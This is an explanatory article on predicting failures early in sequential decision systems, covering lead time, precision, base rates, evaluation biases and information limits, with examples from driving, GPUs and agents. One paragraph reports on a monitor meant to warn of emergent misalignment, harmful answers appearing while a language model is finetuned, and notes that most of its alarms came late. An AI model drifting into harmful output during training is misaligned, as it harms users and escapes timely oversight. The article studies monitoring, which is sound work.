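# Predicting failures early in sequential decision systems: how lead time trades against accuracy

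## What does it mean to predict a failure early?

A sequential decision system is a machine or program that repeatedly observes its situation and chooses an action, which helps determine the situation it observes next. Examples include feedback controllers in factories, self-driving cars, reinforcement-learning agents (programs that learn by trial and error from a reward signal) and language-model agents (language models that use software tools to work through a task). Because each action affects what comes next, such a system often goes wrong over many steps, so there may be time to notice. A failure predictor is a second program that watches the system and raises an alarm before the failure happens. An earlier alarm leaves more time to act but is more likely to be wrong.

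*Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Hecker, Dai and Van Gool, 2018) describes a system that warns a car's human driver when automated control is likely to fail. Its driving model takes front-camera video and recent speed and steering, and outputs a steering angle and a speed four times a second. A second network, with nearly the same architecture, labels the coming scene "safe" or "hazardous" so that the car can alert its driver in time to take over. Hecker and colleagues trained the driving model on one third of about 150,000 recorded sequences from Swiss roads, trained the predictor on another third and tested both on the rest. The predictor needed separate recordings because a driving model makes few mistakes on those it has learned from, which would leave too few failures to train on.

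To measure how early a warning came, researchers must first define what counts as a failure and when it happens. Hecker and colleagues count a failure whenever the model's steering or speed differs from the human driver's by more than a fixed threshold. Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020), in *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, use disengagements, when an automatic safety measure or a human makes the self-driving system give up control. Neither event is a crash, or necessarily a mistake by the system. A human driver might have steered differently without the model being wrong, and a test driver may take over out of caution. Telephone networks allow a more precise definition. Salfner and Tschirpke, in *Error Log Processing for Accurate Failure Prediction*, studied a commercial system whose specification allowed at most 0.01 percent of calls in any five-minute interval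 to take longer than 250 milliseconds to answer. They dated each failure to the slow request that pushed an interval over that limit.

### Prediction, detection and diagnosis

Prediction means anticipating a failure before it happens, detection means recognising one that has begun, and diagnosis means finding out why it happened. In the car, a predictor warns that a failure looks likely in the next few seconds, a detector reports that the car has left its lane, and an engineer later works out that low sun had blinded the camera.

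Detection, diagnosis and prediction depend on one another. Irrera (2018), in *Fault Injection for Online Failure Prediction Assessment and Improvement*, inserted software faults into Windows machines to make them fail. He needed detectors to record when each failure occurred so that he could label the data for training his predictors. Diagnosis can also come before the failure. Salfner (2012), in *Proactive Fault Management*, places it between the prediction and the choice of a countermeasure, since the right countermeasure depends on the cause.

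Published work does not always distinguish prediction from detection. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses "failure prediction" for a frame-by-frame check of the road map that a car builds from its sensors, so that the system can reject or flag a bad map as it appears. This check detects bad maps, but it can also serve as a predictor of the bad manoeuvre that a bad map may lead to some seconds later. Whether it counts as detection or prediction therefore depends on which event is defined as the failure.

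### From the first sign to the failure

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the automated car leaves its lane at second 20 of a drive. At second 12, a crowded junction comes into view. This is the first sign, the earliest moment when the observations differ from those of an uneventful drive. At second 15, the failure score, the number the predictor outputs at each step, reaches the warning threshold and the alarm sounds. At second 18.5, the car passes the point of no return, after which no braking or steering could keep it in its lane.

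The lead time is the time of the failure minus the time of the alarm, which here is five seconds. Whether that is enough depends on the planned response. If this driver needs three seconds to look up, grasp the situation and take the wheel (real takeover times have to be measured), the alarm has to come at least three seconds before the point of no return, which is 1.5 seconds before the failure. The required lead time is therefore 4.5 seconds, and the alarm meets it with half a second to spare. An alarm at second 17 would also have correctly predicted the failure, but with only three seconds of lead time it would have come too late to keep the car in its lane.

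Some researchers build this requirement into their accuracy figures. In *Checkpointing strategies with prediction windows*, Aupy, Robert and colleagues (2018) consider long computing jobs that save their state when a predictor signals an upcoming fault. They count a fault as unpredicted if it strikes before the job has had time to save. The same predictor therefore scores worse when saving takes longer.

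The first sign of a failure limits how early an alarm can usefully come, and that sign depends on what the predictor can observe. Kuhn and colleagues therefore combined two models. One uses camera images to detect difficult situations, such as crowded intersections, several seconds in advance, and the other uses the vehicle's state to detect sudden braking or swerving immediately before a failure. For a predictor that observes only the vehicle's state, the first sign of the same failure would come much later.

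In some systems, a fault can cause a failure very quickly. Cerveira, Domingos and colleagues, in *Measuring lead times for failure prediction*, inserted faults into the software layer that lets one server run several virtual machines, and timed how long each fault took to produce an error that a user would notice. Hardware faults, which they imitated by flipping single bits in the processor, took 594 milliseconds on average and never more than 1.2 seconds. Software faults took 54 seconds on average and ranged from 25 milliseconds to almost 14 minutes. The researchers call the time from fault to failure the lead time, though the term usually means the time from alarm to failure. Their measure is the most warning a perfect predictor could give. An actual predictor gives less, because the fault must first leave some trace and the predictor must process it.

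### The standard notation

The usual notation comes from online failure prediction, a branch of research on dependable computing that forecasts failures of a running system from current measurements of it. Irrera takes it over from Salfner, Lenk and Malek's *A survey of online failure prediction methods* (2010). A prediction made at time t concerns the interval

[t + Δtₗ, t + Δtₗ + Δtₚ],

where Δtₗ is the lead time and Δtₚ the prediction period. The target window opens Δtₗ after the prediction and stays open for Δtₚ. The prediction horizon, meaning how far ahead the predictor has to look, is the far edge of the window, Δtₗ + Δtₚ.

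Hoffmann, Salfner and Malek (2004), in *Advanced Failure Prediction in Complex Software Systems*, count a prediction as correct if the failure occurs at least once inside the window. In their account, the lead time Δtₗ must be long enough for the planned response, such as restarting a component or switching to a backup. The designer has more freedom in choosing the prediction period Δtₚ. A longer period makes a prediction more likely to be correct but less informative, as with "a failure some time this week" compared with "a failure between 3:05 and 3:10".

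In this notation, the designer fixes Δtₗ beforehand, but the actual lead time of a correct alarm can fall anywhere between Δtₗ and Δtₗ + Δtₚ.

The two settings also determine which moments count as positive examples. Irrera labels a moment 1 if it lies between Δtₗ + Δtₚ and Δtₗ before the failure, and 0 otherwise. For the car that leaves its lane at second 20, with Δtₗ at three seconds and Δtₚ at two, seconds 15 to 17 get the label 1. Seconds 14 and 18 get the label 0, so an alarm at either moment counts as false even though the car does leave its lane. Other settings would make the same alarms correct, so an accuracy figure means little unless both settings are known.

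### Three different questions

Most published predictors answer one of three questions, and the answers are not comparable as they stand.

Some predictors estimate whether a system will fail at a given time from now. Salfner and Tschirpke's predictor, for example, takes five minutes of error messages from a telephone system and judges whether they resemble messages from five-minute windows that ended five minutes before past failures. Its non-failure training examples came from windows at least 20 minutes from any failure, because it is hard to be sure that a system is healthy any closer to one. The training data therefore separates the two cases more clearly than live operation does, where a predictor must also produce output two or twelve minutes before a failure.

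Others estimate whether the system will fail at any time within the next H steps. Hecker and colleagues write g_t = 1 if the driving model fails at step t and 0 if it does not, and train their predictor on

g_t ∨ g_{t+1} ∨ … ∨ g_{t+m},

where ∨ means "or". The expression equals 1 if at least one of the terms does. They set m to 8, which at four steps a second is two seconds. The window opens at the present moment (Δtₗ is zero), so the output "hazardous" is correct even when the car is already failing. A correct alarm of this kind can come with two seconds of lead time or with none.

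A predictor can also estimate whether a whole episode will end in failure from its prefix, the part observed so far. For example, after the tenth step of a language-model agent repairing a faulty program, a predictor might estimate whether the repaired program will pass its tests. The predictor does not estimate when things go wrong. If the failure is that the task remains undone, it occurs at the end of the episode, so the lead time is the number of steps remaining, which may be unknown when the predictor raises an alarm.

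The time window a prediction covers can greatly change how accurate a predictor appears. Suppose that a system has a 1 percent chance of failing at each step, independently of earlier steps, and that an episode lasts at most 200 steps. At the start of an episode, the chance of failure is 1 percent at the next step, about 8 percent within the next eight steps, and about 87 percent before the episode ends. A worthless predictor that always announces a failure would be right at these same rates, depending only on the window.

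Kuhn and colleagues report an accuracy of more than 85 percent seven seconds in advance, with false alarms in 20 percent of the cases without a failure. Their seven seconds cannot be compared directly with Hecker and colleagues' two seconds, because the former is a fixed time before a disengagement, while the latter is a window that starts immediately and ends in a disagreement over steering or speed.

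### Counting correct and false alarms

Plain accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, is a poor measure when failures are rare. Hoffmann and colleagues had 1,080 observations of a telecommunication platform, and a failure followed in 96 of them. A predictor that never raised an alarm would have been right in the other 984, or 91 percent (they report roughly 89 percent, but their counts give 91). The table combines their totals with invented results for one predictor at two thresholds.

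| | Failure followed (96) | No failure followed (984) |
|---|---|---|
| High threshold, alarm | 72 | 48 |
| High threshold, no alarm | 24 | 936 |
| Low threshold, alarm | 86 | 172 |
| Low threshold, no alarm | 10 | 812 |

Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of failures that came after an alarm. At the high threshold, recall is 75 percent (72 of 96 failures). Precision is the share of alarms that were followed by a failure. It is 60 percent at the same threshold (72 of 120 alarms), and it also depends on how common failures are. The false-positive rate is the share of cases without a failure in which the predictor raised an alarm, which is 5 percent here (48 of 984). At the low threshold, recall rises to 90 percent, but precision falls to 33 percent and the false-positive rate rises to 17 percent.

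A false-positive rate needs a unit, such as a time step or a five-minute window. For a car that makes four decisions a second, a false-positive rate of 5 percent of steps means about twelve steps with a false alarm in every minute of uneventful driving. If the rate is 5 percent of consecutive five-minute windows, it means about one window with a false alarm in every 100 minutes.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. As Salfner explains, an infinitely high threshold never produces an alarm, so both rates are zero, while an infinitely low one always produces an alarm, so both are one. A predictor that guesses at random follows the diagonal between these corners, and a perfect one goes through the top left corner, with full recall and no false alarms. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area beneath it, which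 is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect predictor. Neither axis shows time, so each curve applies to only one choice of Δtₗ and Δtₚ, and a predictor with an excellent curve at a lead time of one second may have a mediocre one at ten seconds.

### The trade-off in its simplest form

An alarm sounds the first time the failure score reaches the threshold. Suppose that in the drive that ends at second 20, the score reaches 0.4 at second 15 and 0.7 at second 18. A threshold of 0.7 gives two seconds of lead time, and a threshold of 0.4 gives five. On another day, the car passes a busy junction without trouble, but the score peaks there at 0.5. The lower threshold would call the driver unnecessarily on that drive, while the higher one would not.

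Whatever the numbers, lowering the threshold can only make the first alarm earlier or leave it unchanged, because a score reaches a lower level no later than a higher one. For the same reason, every uneventful drive that set off an alarm before will still do so, and others may too. The size of the tradeoff depends on the predictor. A better one may gain several seconds of warning with very few extra false alarms, while a poor one may add a great many and gain almost nothing.

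False alarms also cause problems. Salfner warns that frequent wrong predictions can leave a computer system less available than it would be with no predictor, since every unnecessary countermeasure takes time and resources. Hecker and colleagues suspect that many drivers would consider a car that occasionally calls for help worse than one with no automation, because they would have to watch the road the whole time anyway.

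Lowering the threshold can also add only so much lead time. Before the first sign of failure, the observations are the same as on an uneventful drive, so the score is the same too. A threshold low enough to raise the alarm then would also raise it on the uneventful drive.

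## How are lead time and accuracy measured together?

Lead time and error rates mean little unless they are reported together at the same threshold. A predictor that raises the alarm at the first step of every episode catches every failure with the longest possible lead time, but it is useless because it also raises the alarm on every episode that goes well. A predictor that raises the alarm only when a car is already crossing the lane marking is almost always right, but the alarm comes too late to be useful.

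### Long lead times with many false alarms

*From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares five predictors on GPUs, the processors that train and run large AI models, in a computing cluster at ByteDance. It defines a failure as a maintenance ticket for a particular fault, so each failure has a recorded time. An alert counts as correct if the ticket follows within 48 hours, the period in which ByteDance's operators can still inspect the processor or move its work elsewhere. The table gives some of the results for Falcon, the researchers' own system, and two alternatives. ChatTime combines a large pretrained model of time series with a simple classifier, and the LSTM is a neural network for sequences.

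| Fault | Predictor | Recall | Precision | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory remapping failure | Falcon | 42% | 61% | 22.0 hours |
| | ChatTime | 31% | 18% | 27.5 hours |
| | LSTM | 88% | 34% | 2.8 hours |
| Unknown power error | Falcon | 70% | 22% | 35.6 hours |
| Uncorrected memory errors | Falcon | 33% | 67% | 17.3 hours |
| | ChatTime | 100% | 5% | 17.9 hours |

ChatTime gave the longest warning of remapping failures, but fewer than one in five of its alerts preceded a failure. It caught every case of uncorrected memory errors about 18 hours ahead and raised 121 false alarms. Falcon's longest lead time was almost 36 hours, with a precision of 22 percent. The reported rates imply that the test data had only six cases of uncorrected memory errors, and Falcon's median lead time of 17 hours for that fault is based on the two it detected.

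Sun and colleagues conclude that an earlier warning is useful only if the precision or number of alerts is comparable. When ByteDance deployed the system to predict remapping failures, it chose a threshold that favoured precision because each alert triggers costly migration and testing. In one month on more than 10,000 GPUs, the system raised 50 alerts, of which engineers confirmed 40. The total number of failures is confidential, so people outside the company can't tell what share of them the system caught.

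### How precision depends on the base rate

The precision of a predictor follows from three numbers: its recall r, its false-positive rate f and the base rate b, the share of cases in which the failure does follow. Among N cases, bN end in failure, and the predictor catches rbN of them. The other (1 − b)N cases are uneventful, and the predictor raises a false alarm in f(1 − b)N of them. Dividing the correct alarms by all the alarms gives:

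precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

For a predictor with a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, the formula gives:

| Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.67 |
| 1% | 0.15 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 |

At the lowest base rate, 100,000 cases include 100 failures. The predictor catches 90 of them and raises 4,995 false alarms. Its false-positive rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.09 percent for half of its alarms to be correct at the same recall.

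When failures are rare, raising alarms earlier can therefore greatly reduce precision. Suppose the base rate is 1 percent, recall is 0.90, and a lower threshold adds a few seconds of warning but raises the false-positive rate from 1 to 2 percent. The two settings would look almost the same on an ROC curve, but precision would drop from 48 to 31 percent.

Many test sets contain a much larger share of failures than the system meets in use, sometimes half, so precision measured on them is too high. *BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark compiled from 162 hours of everyday driving with driver assistance. One of its tasks is to predict whether the driver will take back control within the next three seconds, which happens in 12 percent of the test samples. On the road, the three seconds before each of the 1,793 takeovers add up to about an hour and a half, or roughly 2 percent of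 the time the assistance was active. The share is higher in the test data because *BATON* samples every half second before a takeover but only every two seconds elsewhere, and limits the number of uneventful samples per drive. By the formula, if half of a predictor's alarms are right at a base rate of 12 percent, only about 13 percent would be right at a base rate of 2 percent.

Recall and the false-positive rate do not depend on the proportion of failures in the test set, as long as the cases without failures are typical. A reader who has both can therefore calculate precision for any base rate, which is impossible with only the precision or accuracy from a balanced test set.

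### Longer windows make alarms look better

A predictor that raises alarms at random is right more often when the window is longer, as is the earlier predictor that always announces a failure. If a system has a 0.001 chance of failing at each step, the probability that it fails within H steps of a random alarm is 1 − (1 − 0.001)^H. Precision is then about 1 percent for H = 10, 10 percent for H = 100 and 39 percent for H = 500.

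Precision at each H must therefore be compared with the base rate at the same H. In this system, a precision of 30 percent at H = 100 is about three times that of random alarms, while 45 percent at H = 500 is hardly better than chance.

Recall rises with the window in the same way. *Targeted Event Detection* (2010) uses as its baseline a random detector that raises an alarm with probability α at each step. An event counts as detected if at least one alarm falls in a window of W steps, so the random detector's hit rate is 1 − (1 − α)^W. The paper's window opens when the event begins, but the arithmetic is the same for a window that precedes a failure. With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent of steps, the random detector catches 40 percent of events with a ten-step window and 92 percent with a 50-step window. The area under its curve of hit rate against false-alarm rate per step is W/(W + 1),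 or 0.91 for ten steps. The usual benchmark of 0.5 for random guessing no longer applies, because the hit rate is measured over whole events and the false-alarm rate over single steps.

A long window also produces long lead times by chance. A random alarm within the window is equally likely to fall anywhere in it, so the median lead time of such alarms is about half the window's length. For the 48-hour window in the GPU study, that is 24 hours, close to several of the medians in the table. Sun and colleagues trained Falcon to recognise failures at most six hours away, but more than half of its successful alerts came earlier than that, at times the training data had labelled as uneventful. These faults may show signs well over six hours ahead, or some of the alerts may have been correct by chance. A comparison with randomly timed alerts would help to separate the two explanations, but none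 of the four alternatives that Sun and colleagues tested used random timing.

### Averages that leave out the missed failures

Researchers usually average lead time only over detected failures, since a missed failure has no alarm to measure from. This can make a better predictor look worse. Suppose there are 100 failures and one predictor detects 50 of them, each 10 seconds ahead, so its mean lead time is 10 seconds. A second predictor detects the same 50 just as early and another 40 2 seconds ahead. Its mean lead time is (50 × 10 + 40 × 2)/90, or about 6.4 seconds, although it does at least as well on every failure.

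One remedy is to give each missed failure a lead time of zero. The means are then 5.0 and 5.8 seconds, and the second predictor comes out ahead. Applied to the remapping failures in the GPU study, the same rule reverses the order of two predictors. Falcon missed more than half of the failures, so its median lead time over all of them is zero, while the LSTM's is still positive. (The LSTM also raised several times as many false alarms, so this does not make it the better system.)

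Disease surveillance researchers use a similar measure, the activity monitoring operating characteristic (AMOC) curve. *Improved Disease Outbreak Detection from Out-of-sequence measurements Using Markov-switching Fixed-lag Particle Filters* (2025) describes this curve, which plots the average delay from the start of an outbreak to its detection against the false-alarm rate at each threshold. *Revisiting Non-Specific Syndromic Surveillance* (2021) counts a missed outbreak as detected at its end, so that missing it can never improve the average. The paper also measures the area under the curve only up to a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, because health authorities could not use a system with a higher rate.

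An average can also hide how few alarms came early. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a monitor meant to warn, while a language model is being trained, before its harmful answers exceed 6 percent. The mean lead time across 24 alarms was +0.4 training steps, but only 4 of them came before the limit was crossed. Another 16 came at the same step, and 4 came afterwards.

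The lead time also depends on when the alarm is considered to start. Suppose the failure score rises above the threshold for a single step 12 seconds before a failure, falls back, and then stays above it for the last 3 seconds. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026), a paper on predicting when another car will change lanes, distinguishes a first-touch lead time (12 seconds here) from a sustained one (3 seconds). Using the first-touch lead time may count a blip unrelated to the failure as an early warning.

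*A Transferable Autologistic Model for Predicting Rare Failures in Heterogeneous Equipment* (2026) counts a failure as detected only if the alarm stays on until the failure occurs. If the score drops below the threshold, even briefly, the failure counts as missed unless the alarm comes back on and stays on. But the paper counts each uninterrupted false alarm once, regardless of how long it lasts. An alarm that never switched off would therefore catch every failure with the longest possible lead time, and would produce about one false alarm between consecutive failures. Counting the hours spent under a false alarm would remove this advantage.

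### Accuracy at fixed distances before the failure

The simplest way to measure lead time and accuracy together is to test a predictor at several fixed times before the failure, such as one, two and five seconds, and report its accuracy at each. Kuhn and colleagues' figure for seven seconds before a disengagement is one such measurement.

In a similar test on driver takeovers, Wang and colleagues hid the driver's pedal and steering inputs from the predictor and left a minimum gap between the end of each positive sample and the driver's first action. Average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve, fell from 0.067 with a half-second gap to 0.056 with a one-second gap and 0.030 with a two-second gap. Random guessing would score the base rate, which was 0.035 for the one-second gap. A longer gap leaves fewer positive samples, which lowers the base rate, so part of the decline may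 not be a loss of skill.

Such curves show how quickly the signs of failure weaken at longer lead times, but not how often a predictor would raise an alarm in use. A test at fixed distances from the failure gives the predictor one chance per episode to raise a false alarm, while a running predictor has one at every step. If the false-positive rate is 5 percent at each of 100 steps and the errors are independent, about 99 percent of uneventful episodes will contain a false alarm. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true share is lower and has to be measured over whole episodes.

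### Lead time at a fixed false-alarm rate

Researchers can compare predictors by allowing each the same number of false alarms and then measuring recall and lead time. In the lane-change study, the researchers took the predictor's highest score on each recording of a car that stayed in its lane, then chose the lowest threshold that no more than 5 percent of these scores reached. The false-alarm rate therefore applies to whole recordings, which accounts for the predictor's repeated chances to raise a false alarm during each one.

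*Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) sets a yearly false-alert budget for each financial security its model monitors. The alert threshold is chosen on one dataset and applied unchanged to another, so the actual number of false alerts can differ from the budget.

| Budget of false alerts per year | Actual false alerts per year | Recall | Median lead time |
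|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 11.5% | 5.4 trading days |
| 1 | 1.03 | 24.1% | 5.9 trading days |
| 2 | 1.64 | 42.5% | 6.5 trading days |

Recall almost quadruples from the first row to the last, while the median lead time grows by only a day. An alert counted as correct only if it came within ten trading days of the event, so random timing would give a median of about 5.5 days. Nearly all the useful information in this table is therefore in the recall column, and the lead times alone would make the three settings look much alike.

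Researchers can instead hold recall constant. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) compares methods for detecting faulty sensors by setting each method's threshold so that it misses 5 percent of the faults, then reporting its false-alarm rate and average delay. Each average delay then covers the same share of the faults, which largely removes the bias from missed failures.

### Recall that counts only timely alarms

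If the required lead time is known, researchers can build it into recall by counting predictions that come too late as misses. In the earlier example of computing jobs that save their state (checkpointing), a prediction is too late if it leaves no time to save. Aupy, Robert and colleagues argue in *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2018) that the rest of the lead-time distribution is then irrelevant.

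Their analysis of the time lost shows why one number can be enough. Let C be the time it takes to save, T the interval between regular saves and μ the mean time between faults. In a companion paper, Aupy, Robert and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of fault prediction on checkpointing strategies*, derive the fraction of time that a job wastes if it acts on every prediction. Leaving out the time needed to restart, it is

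C/T + (1/μ) × [(1 − r)T/2 + (r/p)C],

where p is precision and r is the recall of timely predictions. The first term is the cost of regular saves. The second is the work lost to faults without a timely warning, on average half an interval each, and the third is the cost of the extra saves that predictions set off. Lead time enters only through r.

Suppose that saving takes 10 minutes, faults occur once a day on average and precision is 80 percent. With the best choice of T, a job without a predictor wastes 11.8 percent of its time. With a recall of 70 percent, the waste falls to 7.1 percent. If half of those detections come too late to be useful, the effective recall is 35 percent and the waste is 9.8 percent, assuming precision stays the same. Late alarms would thus remove more than half of the predictor's benefit, and this loss would not show up in an ordinary recall figure or a median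 lead time.

When users need different lead times, researchers can report this recall for several of them. Wang and colleagues did so for takeovers, this time letting the predictor observe the driver's pedals and steering. At one false alarm per hour of driving, their standard model predicted 28.1 percent of takeovers. It predicted 27.7 percent at least one second ahead, 24.0 percent at least two seconds ahead and 12.4 percent at least three. Almost all of these warnings came early enough for a response that takes one second, but fewer than half came early enough for one that takes three.

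This measure gives no credit for extra lead time, which is reasonable when the response gains nothing from it. *Argus* (2026) ran jobs on rented cloud servers that the provider can withdraw at short notice. Whenever a predictor warned of an interruption, the jobs saved their state and moved to another server. Interruptions came every 20 seconds on average, and a lead time of 2 seconds was enough to avoid losing any work. Raising it to 60 seconds brought no further benefit and increased the total running time from 73 to 218 seconds, because the jobs kept moving unnecessarily.

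Acting too early is also wasteful in machine maintenance, because it discards a part that could have kept working. In *Hidden Markov Models and their Application for Predicting Failure Events*, Hofmann and Tashman (2020) therefore plot the risk of failure against hours of operation. An operator who accepts a 12.5 percent risk, for example, can choose the predictor that lets the machine run longest at that risk.

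### The frontier of accuracy and earliness

If the required lead time is unknown, researchers can compare predictors across all their settings. *When Evidence is Sparse* (Baidya, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does this for predictors of failure in dialogues and in tasks carried out by language-model agents. Each threshold gives one accuracy and one earliness, which the paper defines as the share of the episode that has passed when the alarm sounds, so lower is better. The frontier consists of the settings that no other setting beats on one measure without losing on the other.

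The hypervolume summarises the frontier as a single number. It is the area of all combinations of accuracy and earliness that at least one setting matches or beats, measured from a fixed worst case. Suppose that a predictor has three settings, with accuracies of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.85 at earliness 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and that the worst case is zero accuracy at the end of the episode. The area has three strips:

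0.3 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.575.

A second predictor has a single setting, with 0.90 accuracy at earliness 0.8. Its peak accuracy is higher, but its hypervolume is only 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.18.

Baidya and colleagues found a similar contrast on a set of appointment-booking dialogues. One failure score had a maximum accuracy of 81.1 percent and a hypervolume of 0.118, while another had a maximum accuracy of 79.7 percent and a hypervolume of 0.511. The more accurate score rose only late in the dialogue, when little time remained to act.

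The hypervolume also has weaknesses. It counts performance at every point of the episode, including points too late for any response. If responding takes half the episode, only settings with an earliness of 0.5 or less matter, and a predictor with a smaller total area may do better at those settings. A method with more settings can also cover more area, so Baidya and colleagues kept at most 11 settings per method. They average earliness only over episodes with an alarm, which brings back the bias from missed failures. To check for this bias, they also plot recall against earliness.

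### Lead time as a share of the episode

Earliness is measured as a fraction of the episode, but the time needed to respond is measured in seconds or steps. A lead time of 10 percent is 2 seconds in a 20-second episode and a minute in a ten-minute one. *ReAP* (2026) also divides each lead time by the length of the episode, which is a robot's attempt at a task. It averages only over detected failures, and one of the predictors it compares had a larger mean lead time but caught few of the failures. A vision-language model estimated the moment of failure from 23 points in each failed attempt. These points are about 4 percent of the episode apart, so differences in lead time smaller than that may mean little.

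A long lead time can result from how long the system lasted. *Auditing Frozen-Encoder Anomaly Detection Across Mechanical Systems* (2026) re-examined a detector named Aether on bearings that had run until they failed. The median lead time was 190 minutes, but nearly every alarm came at about 20 percent of the bearing's life. The evaluation had set a boundary at that point, which nobody can locate until the bearing has failed. Lead time and total lifetime had a perfect rank correlation, so a longer lead time meant only that the bearing had lasted longer. When the evaluation used a starting period of fixed duration instead, Aether gave useful warnings for six of nine bearings, with a median lead time of 1.5 minutes. A conventional method gave useful warnings for all nine, with a median lead time of 74 minutes.

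The length of an episode can also give away its outcome. A robot that completes its task stops, while one that fails often continues until time runs out. Suppose that every successful attempt takes between 200 and 300 steps and every failed one lasts 500. A predictor that ignores the robot and raises the alarm at step 301 then has perfect recall, no false alarms and a lead time of 199 steps, or 40 percent of the episode. It has only noticed that the robot is late. (A predictor may likewise recognise hard tasks instead of failing attempts, a particular problem with language-model agents.)

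*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) guards against this by counting an alarm as early only if it comes before the shortest successful attempt at the same task would have ended. Until then, the fact that an attempt is still running does not indicate whether it will fail. On one set of simulated robot tasks, a monitor that kept learning during use raised early alarms in 48 percent of failing episodes, compared with 39 percent for a monitor that did not. It also had slightly fewer early false alarms (7.3 versus 9.0 percent). The paper notes that an alarm that is early by this measure may still come after the failure has become unavoidable.

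## Why do predictions get worse further ahead?

In the *BATON* test, average precision fell by more than half when the gap between the prediction and the driver's takeover grew from half a second to two seconds. A better predictor might have lost less precision, but even the best possible one usually does worse further ahead, because there is more time between the alarm and the failure for events that no earlier observation could have revealed.

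### What the present reveals about a later failure

Mutual information, written I(A; B), measures how much an observer learns about A, on average, by seeing B. It is zero if the two are independent. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (Catt, 2026) explains why it limits every predictor. Catt scores a forecast by its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happened. Always stating the base rate, which requires no observations, gives a baseline average loss. A predictor can reduce its average loss below that baseline by at most the mutual information between the outcome and what it observes.

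The main result about how information fades is the data-processing inequality. If A affects C only through B, then C contains at most as much information about A as B does. For example, a photocopy of a photocopy can lose more of the original's detail, but it can't recover detail the first copy lost. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) sums this up as "No amount of processing is a substitute for having sufficient, salient data."

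The inequality applies directly to failures in a stationary Markov process. In a Markov process, the next state depends only on the present state and on chance, so earlier states make no further difference. The process is stationary if its statistics stay the same over time. Let F be a failure at some fixed time, B the system's state k steps earlier and A its state k + 1 steps earlier. The information that A and B together contain about F can be split in two ways:

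I(F; A, B) = I(F; B) + I(F; A | B) = I(F; A) + I(F; B | A).

Here I(F; A | B) is what A adds for someone who already knows B. In a Markov process it adds nothing, so that term is zero and

I(F; B) = I(F; A) + I(F; B | A) ≥ I(F; A),

because the last term can't be negative. Since the process is stationary, it makes no difference which moment F refers to. The present state therefore contains no more information about a failure k + 1 steps away than about one k steps away. *Information-Theoretic Characterization of Macroscopic Chaos Emerging from the Chemical Master Equation* (2026) uses the same steps to show that the concentrations in a chemical reaction can only lose information about their starting values.

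A similar argument covers recall and false alarms. Someone who knows only the later state B can imitate any alarm rule that uses the older state A. They draw a random earlier state, in proportion to how often each one precedes B, and apply the rule to it. The resulting alarms have the same recall and false-positive rate as the original ones. So any ROC curve achievable k + 1 steps ahead is also achievable k steps ahead, and the best possible curve can only stay the same or get worse as the horizon grows.

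Predictors that judge a whole episode from its prefix face a different situation, because the event stays fixed while the observations accumulate. If O₁, …, Oₜ are the observations so far, then

I(F; O₁, …, Oₜ₊₁) = I(F; O₁, …, Oₜ) + I(F; Oₜ₊₁ | O₁, …, Oₜ),

and again the last term can't be negative. This holds for any process, Markov or not, since someone with the longer prefix can always ignore the newest observation. It is a statement about averages and about ideal predictors, though. In a single episode a new observation may be misleading, and a trained predictor may handle long prefixes badly.

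These inequalities don't determine how fast the information fades. In *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes*, Sober and Steel (2013) study how much information a population's present state provides about its past. Mutual information is symmetric, so their answer also applies to the future. In a Markov process with a finite number of states, information falls to zero exponentially fast if the transition probabilities are constant, every state can eventually lead to every other, and the process isn't locked into a fixed cycle. They also warn that the data-processing inequality only compares points along one causal chain. It doesn't imply that every near event is easier to predict than every distant one. For example, gradual wear may make a bearing's failure predictable weeks ahead, while a puncture may be unpredictable even one second ahead.

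### A worked example

Suppose that x is the deviation of a machine's temperature from its average, in suitable units, and that it changes at each step according to

x(t+1) = 0.95 x(t) + e(t),

where e(t) is normally distributed noise with mean zero, independent from step to step. The machine fails whenever x exceeds 2. If the variance of x is to stay at 1, the noise must have variance 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, or a standard deviation of 0.31. A normally distributed quantity with standard deviation 1 exceeds 2 about 2.3 percent of the time, which is the base rate.

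Applying the equation twice gives x(t+2) = 0.95² x(t) + 0.95 e(t) + e(t+1). After k steps, the starting value has shrunk by a factor of 0.95ᵏ and k noise terms have accumulated, the older ones shrunk in the same way. The forecast therefore has

mean = 0.95ᵏ x(t),

variance = 0.0975 × (1 + 0.95² + … + 0.95²⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾) = 1 − 0.95²ᵏ.

As k grows, the mean approaches 0 and the variance approaches 1. These are the long-run mean and variance of x, so the forecast eventually stops depending on the present temperature.

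Now suppose the alarm sounds whenever x exceeds 2 at present, and counts as correct if x also exceeds 2 exactly k steps later. Numerical integration over the joint distribution of the two values gives the precision in the table. The last column is Catt's formula for the information that x(t) contains about x(t+k), −½ ln(1 − 0.95²ᵏ), in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. (For the same process, Catt's text gives more than 0.5 nats at ten steps, which doesn't follow from his formula.)

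| Steps ahead | Forecast mean | Forecast standard deviation | Precision | Information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 x | 0.31 | 0.70 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 0.77 x | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.60 x | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.36 x | 0.93 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 40 | 0.13 x | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Precision sinks towards the base rate of 0.023, which random alarms would also achieve, and not to zero.

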